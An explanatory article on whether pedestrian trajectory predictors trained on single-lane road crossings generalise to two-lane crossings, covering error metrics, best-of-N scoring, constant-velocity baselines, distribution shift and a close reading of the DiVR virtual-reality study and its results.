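# Do pedestrian trajectory predictors trained on single-lane roads work on two-lane crossings?

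## What does a pedestrian trajectory predictor do, and how is its error measured?

A pedestrian trajectory predictor forecasts where a walking person will be over the next few seconds. It takes the person's recent positions, and sometimes a description of the surroundings, and outputs a list of future positions. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025) lists robot navigation, crowd modelling and sports analysis among the uses of trajectory prediction. The stakes are higher for automated vehicles. Pedestrians make up 23% of the roughly 1.35 million people who die in road traffic each year, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *A Review of Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods Based on Deep Learning Technology* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

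Early predictors were hand-written rules of motion. Most current ones are neural networks that learn from recordings of people walking in particular places. In *DiVR*, Franco Gallo, Wu and Sassatelli (2024) tested how predictors trained on single-lane roads perform on two-lane crossings. Such tests measure error in metres. Whether a metre is a large error depends on how many guesses the model had and on how large an error a much simpler method would have made on the same walks.

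### From past positions to a driving plan

Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, describe how a predictor works within Autoware Mini, open-source driving software that has run on a Lexus in the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Laser scanners produce a cloud of points, in which a detector finds pedestrians and cars. A tracker links each person's detections over time into a path. The predictor extends that path into the future, and the planner chooses a course and speed that keep the vehicle clear of the predicted path. The predictor receives new positions every 0.4 seconds, so it has to finish each forecast within that time. A noisy detection can distort the tracked path and therefore the forecast, making the car brake for a pedestrian who was not going to step into the road.

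The observation window is the stretch of past movement the model receives, and the forecast horizon is how far ahead it predicts. On ETH/UCY, the most widely used set of recordings (five outdoor scenes, a little under an hour in all), researchers conventionally give the model eight positions 0.4 seconds apart and have it predict the next twelve, which makes a window of 3.2 seconds and a horizon of 4.8. Franco Gallo and colleagues used a similar 3-second window, with two positions a second, and a 5-second horizon. Windows and horizons vary more in datasets recorded from vehicles. In *Snapshot*, Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024) list a 1-second window and an 8-second horizon for the Waymo Open Motion dataset, against 5 and 6 seconds for Argoverse 2. Errors usually grow with time, so a score over eight seconds can't be compared directly with a score over five.

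### Average and final displacement error

Nearly all papers in the field report two numbers. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and the true position, averaged over all forecast steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step alone. For N people and T forecast steps, with p for a true position and p̂ for a predicted one,

$$ADE = \frac{1}{N\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_{i,t}-p_{i,t}\rVert \qquad FDE = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat{p}_{i,T}-p_{i,T}\rVert$$

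The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance on the ground.

Suppose a person walks towards a road at one metre per second, and a model forecasts their next four positions, one per second, straight ahead. After the first second, the person slows down and drifts to the left. In the coordinates below, the first number is metres forward and the second is metres to the left.

| Step | Forecast | True position | Distance |
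|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.0 m |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (1.7, 0.4) | 0.5 m |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (2.4, 0.8) | 1.0 m |
| 4 | (4, 0) | (3.1, 1.2) | 1.5 m |

At step 4 the forecast is 0.9 m too far forward and 1.2 m too far right, so by Pythagoras it is √(0.81 + 1.44) = 1.5 m from the true position. The ADE is (0 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 1.5) / 4 = 0.75 m and the FDE is 1.5 m. The FDE is often about twice the ADE because most errors grow steadily along the path.

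Both measures ignore the direction of the error. A forecast that is a metre off along the pavement gets the same score as one that wrongly places the pedestrian a metre into the road, although only the second error matters to a driver.

### One forecast or the best of twenty

A person at a kerb may step out or wait, and a single forecast cannot cover both. A network trained on both outcomes tends to predict roughly their average, a weakness that Gu and colleagues attribute to older recurrent networks. That average would have the person stop partway across the road, which hardly anyone does. Many newer models therefore output several forecasts for the same person.

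To score these, researchers usually keep only the forecast closest to what happened and discard the rest. This is best-of-N scoring, and the resulting average error has the name minADE. With K forecasts per person,

$$minADE_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}^{\,k}_{i,t}-p_{i,t}\rVert$$

Some authors pick the best forecast for each person separately, as here. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a stricter formula, based on the best single set of forecasts for everybody in the scene.

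Suppose the model outputs three forecasts for the walker above. The first is the straight line, with an ADE of 0.75 m. The second has the person stop after one second, with an ADE of 1.21 m. The third bends left and stays within 0.1 m of the true path throughout, with an ADE of 0.075 m. The minADE is 0.075 m, a tenth of the straight line's error, even if the model rated the straight line as by far the most likely. Adding forecasts can lower the minADE but never raise it.

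*Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) shows how much extra forecasts lower the error in practice. It tests five well-known neural predictors on ETH/UCY, first with twenty forecasts per person and then with one. The last row is a simple baseline with no learning.

| Predictor | ADE, best of 20 | ADE, one forecast |
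|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.271 m | 0.555 m |
| Social-Implicit | 0.332 m | 0.733 m |
| Social GAN | 0.477 m | 0.774 m |
| AgentFormer | 0.233 m | 0.891 m |
| Y-Net | 0.399 m | 1.117 m |
| Constant velocity | – | 0.520 m |

Going from twenty forecasts to one changes the ranking of the networks as well as the size of their errors. AgentFormer ranks first with twenty forecasts and fourth of the five networks with one, so no single factor converts the errors in one column to those in the other. Y-Net's row deserves less weight because the team could not reproduce its published results.

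It is also unclear what the best-of-20 column measures. The test uses the true path to select which forecast to score, which *Vision-based Multi-future Trajectory Prediction* (2023) describes as a leak of information into the test. A vehicle in traffic cannot select a forecast this way because it does not yet know the true path. A set of forecasts scattered widely enough will nearly always contain a good one. *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2022) demonstrates this with a hand-made predictor that takes a person's last velocity and fans out twenty evenly spread paths. It matched or beat leading networks on the best-of-20 score, and looked poor only when the researchers counted collisions between the predicted paths.

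Producing more forecasts for each pedestrian can make a vehicle's planner react unnecessarily. Zabolotnii and colleagues give the example of someone walking along the pavement, where one unlikely forecast out of many crosses the road and the vehicle responds to it. In their Tartu data, the network GATraj had an average error of 1.87 m with one forecast and 0.92 m with the most accurate of ten.

Even so, best-of-20 remains the standard. Lee, Bae and Jeon (2026) use it in *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* and report an ADE of 0.20 m and an FDE of 0.29 m on ETH/UCY. Those figures can't be used to judge the errors at two-lane crossings, because Franco Gallo and colleagues scored only one forecast per person.

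### The constant-velocity baseline

The simplest forecast assumes that a person keeps walking at the current speed and in the current direction. It needs only the last two observed positions:

$$\hat{p}_{t+k} = p_t + k\,(p_t - p_{t-1})$$

where k counts the steps ahead. Nothing in it comes from training.

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller et al., 2019) compared this formula with neural networks on the five ETH/UCY scenes. With one forecast, the formula had an average error of 0.39 m, while the two best single-forecast networks had errors of 0.44 and 0.45 m. The team then added random noise to the walking direction, generated twenty paths and scored only the best one. This reduced the formula's error to 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for Social GAN under the same rule.

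The explanation is mostly that people walk straight. Over a few seconds, someone on an open pavement keeps a steady pace, and each step looks like the one before. Schöller and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 or more between successive movements in the observation window. When they gave the networks only the latest movement, the errors did not get worse. For such a walker, the last step contains nearly all the useful information in the earlier movements, so a network with thousands of adjustable numbers can improve the prediction little and can easily make it worse.

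The baseline fails when people change how they are moving. It predicts that a person standing at the kerb will stand there indefinitely. If that person sets off at 1.4 m/s just as the forecast begins, the error after five seconds is 7 m. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp describe such starts and stops as common in traffic, and none of the five networks they examined predicted their example correctly either.

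Evidence is mixed on whether trained networks beat the baseline near roads. In *Snapshot*, Uhlemann and colleagues trained a small network on pedestrians from Argoverse 2, a collection recorded by vehicles in city traffic, and it cut the average error over six seconds from the baseline's 0.793 m to 0.567 m. In Tartu, none of four networks beat the baseline's 1.605 m when limited to one forecast. The training data seems to be an important difference between the two studies. The *Snapshot* network was tested on data from the same collection it was trained on, whereas the Tartu networks were trained on ETH/UCY and a similar set of campus recordings, with no data from Estonian streets. Noise from the vehicle's own detector and tracker probably also contributed to the difference in results.

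The constant-velocity baseline's error also depends a lot on the recordings. It was 0.39 m in one study and about 1.6 m in another. Both studies measured ADE over 4.8 seconds with the same formula, although Zabolotnii and colleagues recomputed it at every new position. An error in metres is therefore hard to judge without the constant-velocity error on the same walks.

### Distribution shift

A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift. Write x for what the model receives, such as the past positions, and y for the path the person then takes. The training data follow some joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

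$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The first factor describes which inputs occur and how often, and the second describes what people do next, given an input. Either can change, and the two changes harm the predictions in different ways.

A wider road or different starting points will change P(x), giving the model inputs that were rare or absent in training. For example, Schöller and colleagues trained a simple network on four of the ETH/UCY scenes and tested it on the fifth, Hotel, where its average error was 1.59 m, compared with 0.27 m for constant velocity. Most people walked horizontally across the picture in the training scenes but vertically in Hotel, and the network had learned the layout of the training scenes even though it was never given a map. The error fell to 0.45 m when the team gave the network changes in position instead of absolute positions, and to 0.30 m when they also randomly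 rotated the training paths.

A change in P(y | x) is harder to repair, because the right answer for the same input is now different. For example, a pedestrian at the new place may walk on after approaching the kerb exactly as people did in the training recordings, at the same pace and from the same side, even though those people stopped. More recordings from the old place would only reinforce the wrong answer. Whether two inputs are the same, though, depends on what the model receives. If it receives only positions, x does not include a traffic light that exists only at the new place, so people's response to the light looks like a change in P(y | x). If x includes the light, the situation is instead an unfamiliar input, which a model has at least some chance of handling.

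A random split of the data cannot reveal either change. The researcher shuffles all the samples, trains on perhaps 70% of them and tests on some of the rest, so both parts come from the same P(x, y). The roads are equally wide in both, and the people who stop at a given kerb in the training part stop there in the test part too. The test error estimates how the model will do on more data of the same kind, and it would be the same whether or not the model fails at the next crossing. If the samples are short slices of recordings, overlapping slices of one person's walk can even end up in both the training and test parts.

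Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, measured how much error on unfamiliar scenes a random split fails to reveal. They divided about 45,000 driving scenes from the Waymo data in several ways and trained five predictors from scratch each time. After a random split, the average minADE (best of six) was 0.4% higher on the test scenes than on held-out scenes similar to the training data. The gap was about 13% when they kept back whole groups of road layouts, and 24% when they tested on the most crowded scenes with the irrelevant road users removed. These percentages may not carry over to pedestrians at crossings, because the study covers driving scenes in general. Some of the gaps may also exist because the test scenes are harder, not because they are unfamiliar. That explanation is less convincing for the road layouts, because the ones held back were mostly plain,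 straight corridors and the models had trained on the complicated ones.

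## How was the single-lane to two-lane test carried out?

Franco Gallo and colleagues trained three predictors on recordings of people crossing single-lane roads and tested them on recordings of people crossing two-lane roads. This is called zero-shot transfer because the training included no data from two-lane roads. All the recordings come from virtual reality, where participants walked while a headset showed them a street.

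The lane test is one of several in the paper. For the main comparison, the team split the whole dataset into 70% for training, 15% for validation (checking a model's progress during training) and 15% for testing. In other tests, they held back data from certain people or tasks.

### The CREATTIVE3D recordings

CREATTIVE3D, a French research project running from 2022 to 2026, studies how people with normal and simulated low vision find their way through complex surroundings. The researchers want to use the results to design virtual-reality material for low-vision training and rehabilitation. *CREATTIVE3D multimodal dataset of user behavior in virtual reality*, the public record of the project's recordings, gives their main aim as analysing how simulated low vision affects behaviour at road crossings, and does not mention lanes. Franco Gallo's team used the difference between the streets to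 study a separate question, whether trajectory predictors trained on single-lane roads work on two-lane crossings.

Wu, Robert and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring, walking, and interacting in virtual reality with simulated low vision* that the dataset contains 40 hours of data and 2.6 million body poses. To simulate low vision, the software tracks the participant's eyes and adds a scotoma, a blind spot in the centre of the visual field. Macular degeneration, a common eye disease of old age, causes a similar loss. The dataset covers both real and simulated walking.

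*Visualizing Multimodal UX and Human Motion data in 3D scenes* (Robert, Quere and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what participants did. Forty people took part in 24 road-crossing scenarios of one to two minutes each. Each scenario was a fixed sequence of tasks. In one example, the participant picks up a box, presses the button at a traffic light, crosses the road, puts the box in a bin and crosses back. Franco Gallo and colleagues count six scenarios, not 24. The two counts would agree if each participant did six scenarios under four conditions (normal or low vision, combined with real or simulated walking), but neither paper gives this explanation.

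The six scenarios vary in difficulty. In simple tasks the participant only has to walk somewhere. Complex tasks add interactions, such as pressing the button to turn the traffic light green before crossing.

The headset recorded the position and direction of the head. Seventeen sensors on the body recorded posture, and another device measured heart rate and skin conductance. The software also logged the current task, the state of the traffic light and the position of every car. This information is exact because the computer generates the virtual street. On a real street, researchers would have to extract it from video or laser scans, with some error.

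The participants walked in a space of 10 by 4 m, which limits how wide the road can be. According to Franco Gallo and colleagues, the two-lane roads add 3.5 m to the crossing. If the first lane is also 3.5 m wide and the virtual street has the same scale as the room, a two-lane road takes up 7 m of the 10 m length, leaving 3 m for the pavements and the starting point, compared with 6.5 m for a one-lane road. A second lane therefore probably changes more than the width of the road, and may also shorten the approach to the kerb or move the places where participants carry out their tasks.

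Franco Gallo and colleagues do not report how many cars drove past, how fast they went, or whether the two lanes carried traffic in opposite directions. They also leave unclear whether every two-lane crossing had a traffic light. These details affect how hard it is to predict pedestrians' movements. A person waiting for a green light will probably set off soon after it changes, whereas a person at a crossing without a light has to judge the traffic.

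### Which recordings were on each side of the split

Franco Gallo and colleagues write that they trained on single-lane scenarios and tested on two-lane ones, but they do not list which of the six scenarios were in each group or how many recordings each group contained. The instructions they published with their code mention a script that creates the training, validation and test lists, but do not explain the lane split either.

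These details could change the size of the test set a lot. If one of the six scenarios had two lanes, and all 40 participants completed it by real walking, once with normal vision and once with low vision, the test set would contain 80 recordings. With three such scenarios, it would contain 240. Each recording yields several samples, since a sample covers eight seconds (three observed and five predicted) and a recording lasts at least a minute. But if only one scenario had two lanes, all the samples would come from the same virtual road, and they would be weak evidence of how the models perform on other roads.

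Participants' tasks also vary between scenarios, so dividing the scenarios by number of lanes could put more of the complex tasks in one group. Some of the error on two-lane roads would then come from unfamiliar tasks. To rule this out, the researchers would need pairs of scenarios with identical tasks and different roads, and they do not say whether the six scenarios include such pairs.

It is also unclear whether the same people appear in both the training and test data. Robert's description suggests that every participant went through every scenario. If so, the models had already trained on single-lane walks by everyone in the two-lane test, unless the team removed people from one of the two sets. For another test, the team held out 10 randomly chosen participants of the 40 and trained on the rest, but they do not mention separating people this way for the lane test.

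The same people appear in the single-lane training data and the two-lane test data, so differences in pace and caution between people cannot explain a rise in error on the two-lane roads. But an automated vehicle in traffic encounters pedestrians who were not in the training data. A model trained on someone's walking speed may predict that person better on a new road than it would predict a stranger, so the test may underestimate the error in traffic.

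The lane split avoids the overlap between training and test data that a random split can cause. The team's code cuts each recording into samples with a sliding window, but all the samples from one walk stay in the same set because each scenario goes entirely into training or test.

Franco Gallo and colleagues also do not say whether the lane test includes recordings with low vision or simulated walking, or which roads they used for validation. If the validation set included two-lane recordings and the team used them to choose which version of a model to keep, the test would be less strict because the roads would not have been entirely new. The paper reports one result per model, with no spread over repeated training runs. Networks trained from different random starting values usually have slightly different errors, so small gaps between the models may be due to chance.

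### What a model receives about a walk

With a 3-second window, a 5-second horizon and two positions a second, the model turns six past head positions into ten future ones:

$$(p_{t-5},\,p_{t-4},\,\dots,\,p_t)\;\longrightarrow\;(\hat{p}_{t+1},\,\hat{p}_{t+2},\,\dots,\,\hat{p}_{t+10})$$

Each p is a pair of coordinates in metres, so the past walk consists of 12 numbers and the forecast of 20. The published recordings contain 125 measurements a second, of which the models use about one in 62. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a person covers 0.7 m between one position used and the next, so a brief hesitation at the kerb can appear in the data as only a slightly shorter step.

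The coordinates are absolute, meaning they give the person's position in the tracked space. A model can therefore learn patterns specific to that space, for example that people stop two metres from one end of the room. Absolute coordinates also led to errors in Schöller's simple network at the Hotel scene.

The simplest model in the paper is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that passes its input through a few layers of weighted sums. Its only input is the pedestrian's past positions, so it makes the same forecast for two people who approach the kerb along the same path, even if one is at a single-lane road and the other is at a two-lane road.

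TRACK is a recurrent network designed to predict the head movements of people watching 360-degree videos. It processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Its inputs are the participant's past positions and gaze direction. Gaze may contain indirect information about the road, since someone facing two lanes may look further across or check for cars on both sides. But TRACK has no description of the street that would connect these glances to a second lane.

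Gallo, Wu and Sassatelli (2024) had already tested the MLP, TRACK and a third model, GIMO, on the same dataset with different tasks and visual conditions in *Human Trajectory Forecasting in 3D Environments*. For the lane test, however, the team reports results only for GIMO and two versions of their own model, DiVR. Without the MLP's error on two-lane roads, readers cannot tell whether information about the scene helped there. The paper also has no constant-velocity baseline, so readers cannot compare the three models with a simple forecast.

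| Model | Past positions | Gaze | 3D shape of the scene | Labelled objects and places | Two-lane result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| TRACK | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GIMO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DiVR-Hom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a uniform graph | Yes |
| DiVR-Het | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a graph with types | Yes |

### GIMO and the point cloud

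GIMO is a transformer, a kind of network that learns which parts of its input to combine. It receives past motion, gaze and a point cloud, which represents the street as a large set of 3D coordinates on the surfaces of the ground, the walls and the objects on the ground.

DiVR handles gaze and the point cloud much as GIMO does, since GIMO was the main inspiration for its design. A network called PointNet++ groups nearby points and summarises the shape of each group as a list of numbers. The model then interpolates between these summaries to describe the part of the scene where the participant is looking. Looking at the far kerb therefore produces a different input from looking at the nearest lane.

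The point cloud therefore contains the extra 3.5 m of a two-lane road, but only as geometry, with no labels marking points as road, pavement or traffic light. Road and pavement are both flat, so unless a kerb separates them clearly, the model has to infer the boundary from how people moved there in training. Franco Gallo and colleagues also point out that a scene point cloud does not capture changes over time. The shape of the street stays the same when a red light turns green or a car starts to brake. When a participant is standing at the kerb, GIMO has to rely mostly on their movement and gaze to predict when they will set off.

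### The scene graph in DiVR

DiVR adds a scene graph, which describes the street as nodes joined by edges, each labelled with the relation between its two nodes. The nodes represent places (the home where participants start, the pavements and the road), the participant, vehicles, traffic lights and buttons. An edge joins the road to each pavement beside it, for example, and another joins a pedestrian waiting at a traffic light to the light.

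Every node has the same set of attributes:

| Node attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A number unique to the node |
| Can interact with other nodes | 0 or 1 |
| Is a fixed place | 0 or 1 |
| Can move | 0 or 1 |
| Traffic-light colour | 0 red, 1 orange, 2 green, −1 for anything else |
| Is present in the scene | 0 or 1 |
| Position | Edges of a surrounding rectangle and its centre |

The graph has no attribute for the number of lanes or the direction of traffic, so a second lane changes only positions. Suppose the researchers measure distances along the 10 m side of the room and divide them by 10 to scale them between 0 and 1. A single-lane road from 2 m to 5.5 m then has edges at 0.20 and 0.55 and its centre at 0.375. Adding a second lane on the far side extends the road to 9 m, which moves its far edge to 0.90 and its centre to 0.55, and also moves the far pavement. The graph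 still has one road node with the same flags.

Each edge has six attributes of its own. Four flags record whether the relation concerns a location, whether it can change over time, whether the two nodes are adjacent and whether they interact. A fifth flag is 1 while the interaction is actually taking place, and the sixth attribute is the distance between the nodes. With these attributes, the model can distinguish a person waiting at a light from one already crossing, even if both have hardly moved in the last half second.

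Franco Gallo and colleagues built two versions of the model. DiVR-Hom uses a homogeneous graph, in which all nodes share one type, all edges share one type, and an attribute distinguishes a car from a pavement. DiVR-Het uses a heterogeneous graph, with five types of node (location, pedestrian, vehicle, button and traffic light) and three types of edge (approach, adjacent and interaction). Networks for heterogeneous graphs usually learn separate weights for each type of relation, so a car approaching the road can affect the forecast through different weights from those for a pavement next to it. The drawback is that there are more weights to learn from the same recordings, and some types of relation may be rare.

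Both versions have more information about the road than GIMO does, since they receive the label "road", the road's exact extent, the colour of the light and the positions of the cars. They do not receive the cars' speeds, but can estimate them from the cars' positions at successive time steps.

### From the graph to one vector

The next stage is a temporal graph convolutional network, which turns the graphs from the observation window into a single list of numbers. At each time step, every node collects information from its neighbours. The model uses an edge-conditioned layer, in which the attributes of an edge determine how information passes along it. The usual form is

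$$h_i' = b + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} F(e_{ji})\,h_j$$

Here h_j is the list of numbers describing node j, N(i) is the set of neighbours of node i, and e_ji holds the attributes of the edge from j to i. F is a small network that converts those attributes into a table of weights, and b is a learned constant. When the participant starts to interact with the traffic light, the "active" flag on their shared edge changes from 0 to 1. F then produces different weights, so the light's colour can affect the participant's node more or less strongly.

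The model then averages over all the nodes in the graph. This is global mean pooling:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V} h_i$$

where V is the set of nodes. The averages for successive time steps are joined end to end, and a final layer of weighted sums converts them into the vector that represents the scene.

Pooling makes the width of the road harder to recover. In the example above, the second lane moved the far edge of the road by 0.35. If the earlier layers leave that number unchanged, it changes the average over a graph of eight nodes by 0.35 / 8, or about 0.04. A car driving 3.5 m along the same axis would change the average by the same amount. The convolutional layers can make the two cases easier to tell apart by encoding roads and cars differently before the averaging, and they can also increase the road's contribution. The paper does not examine what the pooled vector contains,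 so it is unknown how far the trained DiVR models do this.

### Combining the inputs

DiVR has three branches, one for motion, one for gaze with the point cloud, and one for the scene graph. Each uses the Perceiver IO design, which reduces the computation a transformer needs when the input is large. An ordinary transformer compares every element of its input with every other, so 10,000 elements require 100 million comparisons. A Perceiver has a small set of internal vectors that collect information from the input. With 100 vectors, the first step needs only a million comparisons, and later steps compare only the 100 vectors with each other.

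The collecting step is cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q are queries from the internal vectors. K and V contain a key and a value for each element of the input. The product of Q and K scores how well each query matches each key, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

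DiVR also combines the branches with cross-attention. It first relates motion to gaze, so that a glance towards the traffic light can count differently when a person is slowing down than when they are walking steadily. It then adds the scene vector, and a final transformer outputs the forecast. In principle, the same approach path can therefore lead to different forecasts on narrow and wide roads. Whether those differences are correct depends on the weights, which in the lane test are learned only from single-lane roads.

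### What the training rewards

During training, the model adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. DiVR's loss has three parts with equal weight:

$$L_{total} = L_{trans} + L_{rec} + L_{des}$$

L_trans is the average distance between the predicted and true paths. L_rec penalises differences between the model's input and its reconstruction of that input, which helps the encoding keep information about the past walk. L_des measures the error at the final position only.

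The final position has a large influence on the total loss. Each of the ten predicted positions has a weight of 1/10 in L_trans. If L_des uses the same distance, it adds a weight of 1 to the last position, bringing it to 1.1, eleven times the weight of any other. Training therefore favours a model that predicts the destination accurately, even if the path in between is somewhat less accurate.

L_trans sums the errors along the two coordinates, whereas ADE and FDE use straight-line distance. A forecast that is 0.9 m too far forward and 1.2 m too far right has a straight-line error of 1.5 m but counts as 2.1 m in the loss. When people with the same input behave differently, the single forecast with the lowest loss is the median of each coordinate. If six of ten people crossed the road to the same point and the other four waited at the kerb, the best forecast would be the point the six reached.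 A loss based on squared errors would instead favour the mean, which lies partway across. A single forecast trained with L_trans will therefore tend to follow the more common behaviour in the training data. Like ADE and FDE, L_trans does not account for whether an error places the person in the road.

Franco Gallo and colleagues trained DiVR for 100 passes through the data, in batches of 16 samples. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, started at 0.0001 and fell by 1% at a time. The paper doesn't mention any further training on two-lane recordings before the lane test.

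### Do people cross virtual roads as they cross real ones?

Researchers use virtual reality to study crossings because no car can hit the participants. This safety is also the main reason to doubt the results, since people may take risks in front of a virtual car that they would avoid in front of a real one.

*Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Weng, Mukoya and colleagues, 2023) tested how realistic such recordings are. In a space of about 12 by 6 m, 62 people walked through three traffic scenes, including one where they crossed a two-way street away from any marked crossing. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their sense of being present in the scene 5.6 on average, and how closely their behaviour and experience matched real life 5.3. Another 290 people compared paths from virtual reality with paths from real streets, and the team concluded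 that the two were mostly indistinguishable.

These results are encouraging for trajectory prediction, which deals with such paths, but they are weaker evidence about the decision to cross. Participants may be wrong about how they would act in front of real cars, and a path can look natural from above even if the person set off when they would have thought it too dangerous on a real street. To check this, researchers would have to compare when the same people step off a real kerb and a virtual one in similar traffic. Weng and colleagues instead used ratings and judgements of paths.

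Participants may time virtual crossings differently from real ones. *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia*, a study of people who have lost half of their visual field, recommends making car speed and depth easier to perceive in virtual crossings, widening the field of view and making events less predictable. Misjudged speed would affect gap acceptance, a pedestrian's decision that the time before the next car is long enough to cross. If a virtual car is 40 m away and moving at 10 m/s but looks as if it is moving at 8 m/s, the participant has four seconds but believes there are five. A one-second error is more likely to change what happens on a wide road, where crossing takes longer. It matters less when a participant waits for a green light, as in many of the CREATTIVE3D tasks.

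Gaze may differ too. *Reduced field of view alters scanning behaviour* cites several experiments in which people wearing headsets looked around differently from people in similar real situations. GIMO and both versions of DiVR use gaze as an input, so any link they learned in virtual reality between looking and walking may be weaker on a street.

There is some evidence that what people do in virtual streets carries over to real ones. In *Individuals with severely impaired vision can learn useful orientation and mobility skills*, participants learned street-crossing skills in a simulator and then used them at real intersections. The simulator used three large projection screens and did not respond to head movements, so the result may not apply directly to headsets. The participants also learned these skills from an instructor, whereas a predictor has to anticipate what people do without instruction.

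Some of these problems partly cancel out in the lane test. Participants wore the same equipment on single-lane and two-lane roads, so a general tendency to walk slowly in a headset would affect both the training and test data. The increase in error from single-lane to two-lane roads is therefore more likely to carry over to real streets than the exact error in metres. The increase may still differ in real traffic if misjudging speed or distance has a greater effect on wider roads.

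The instructions and the room also affected the recordings. Participants followed a list of tasks and knew they had to cross, sometimes twice, within a space 10 m long. Pedestrians in a city may change their minds or follow a friend across, and they do not have to turn round at the edge of a room. The recordings are probably more regular than real crossings in this respect, which would make them easier to predict.

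The scene graph is also more accurate than one a vehicle could build, because DiVR received the exact road outline and the true colour of the light from the software that drew them. Franco Gallo and colleagues name this dependence on high-quality data as a limitation and suggest using smart-city infrastructure and vehicle sensors in future. A graph from those sources would sometimes omit a car or misplace a road edge, and the lane test does not measure how much such mistakes would add to the error.

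## How large were the errors on two-lane crossings?

On two-lane crossings, all three predictors had an average error of about 1 m over the five-second forecast and about 1.5 m at the end of it. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a pedestrian covers 1.5 m in roughly one second.

Franco Gallo and colleagues also report two other tests of the same models, each with its own training data. One tested them on the 10 held-out participants. For the other, they trained the models on simple crossings and tested them on scenarios in which the participant had to return to the starting point.

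| Model | Unseen people, ADE | Unseen people, FDE | Two-lane, ADE | Two-lane, FDE | Return task, ADE | Return task, FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMO | 0.621 m | 0.994 m | 0.997 m | 1.479 m | 1.296 m | 2.100 m |
| DiVR-Hom | 0.513 m | 0.841 m | 1.011 m | 1.469 m | 1.249 m | 2.183 m |
| DiVR-Het | 0.559 m | 0.828 m | 1.073 m | 1.469 m | 1.384 m | 2.605 m |

Every model was most accurate on unseen people, less accurate on two-lane roads, and least accurate on the return task. A new road therefore reduced accuracy more than new people did, and a new task reduced it most.

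### The rise from familiar roads

The paper does not give the single-lane models' error on single-lane roads, which would be the natural baseline for measuring how much error rises on two-lane crossings. The closest substitute is their error on unseen people, because that test split the data by person and used the same roads for training and testing.

| Model | Rise in ADE, unseen people to two lanes | Rise in FDE |
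|---|---|---|
| GIMO | 0.376 m (61%) | 0.485 m (49%) |
| DiVR-Hom | 0.498 m (97%) | 0.628 m (75%) |
| DiVR-Het | 0.514 m (92%) | 0.641 m (77%) |

The percentages depend on this choice of reference. The paper's main comparison, which drew on the whole dataset, also used familiar roads but had higher errors, with an ADE of 0.757 m for GIMO, 0.621 m for DiVR-Hom and 0.588 m for DiVR-Het. Relative to those figures, ADE rose by 32%, 63% and 82%.

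The models did better on the 10 held-out participants than in the main comparison, which is odd because people they weren't trained on should be harder to predict. Those participants may have been unusually regular walkers, or their recordings may have contained more of the easy stretches. The choice of test walks alone seems able to change the ADE by up to 0.14 m on the same road. The ADE rises by at least 0.24 m on two-lane roads for every model under either reference, so the choice of test walks probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

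### The scene-graph models lose their lead

The two versions of DiVR receive a scene graph with the exact edges of the road, while GIMO has to infer the road from an unlabelled point cloud. The results suggest that the extra information helped less when the road changed, although one would expect it to help most then.

The scene-graph models, DiVR-Hom and DiVR-Het, had smaller errors than GIMO on unseen people but lost most or all of that advantage on two-lane roads. On unseen people, DiVR-Hom's ADE was 17% lower than GIMO's and its FDE was 15% lower, while DiVR-Het's were 10% and 17% lower. On two-lane roads, DiVR-Hom's ADE was 1% higher than GIMO's and DiVR-Het's was 8% higher, and both models' FDEs were just 1 cm lower. The scene-graph models had no consistent advantage on the return task either. DiVR-Hom had the lowest ADE by about 5 cm, but GIMO had the lowest FDE, and DiVR-Het's FDE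 was 24% higher than GIMO's.

A gap of one or two centimetres is too small to rank the models. DiVR's loss of its lead is harder to attribute to chance, because both versions lost it on both measures. But this evidence comes from only two related models on one split of the data.

The graph is useful under other conditions, as Franco Gallo's team showed with an ablation, a test that removes part of a model's input to see how much it contributes. They replaced DiVR-Het's graph with zeros, and separately did the same with its gaze input. They measured the error on simple tasks with normal vision, on complex tasks, and under simulated low vision.

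| Version of DiVR-Het | Simple tasks, ADE / FDE | Complex tasks, ADE / FDE | Low vision, ADE / FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.535 / 0.705 m | 0.695 / 1.218 m | 0.583 / 0.871 m |
| Without graph | 0.622 / 0.949 m | 0.944 / 1.767 m | 0.659 / 1.082 m |
| Without gaze | 0.590 / 0.802 m | 0.793 / 1.391 m | 0.673 / 1.008 m |

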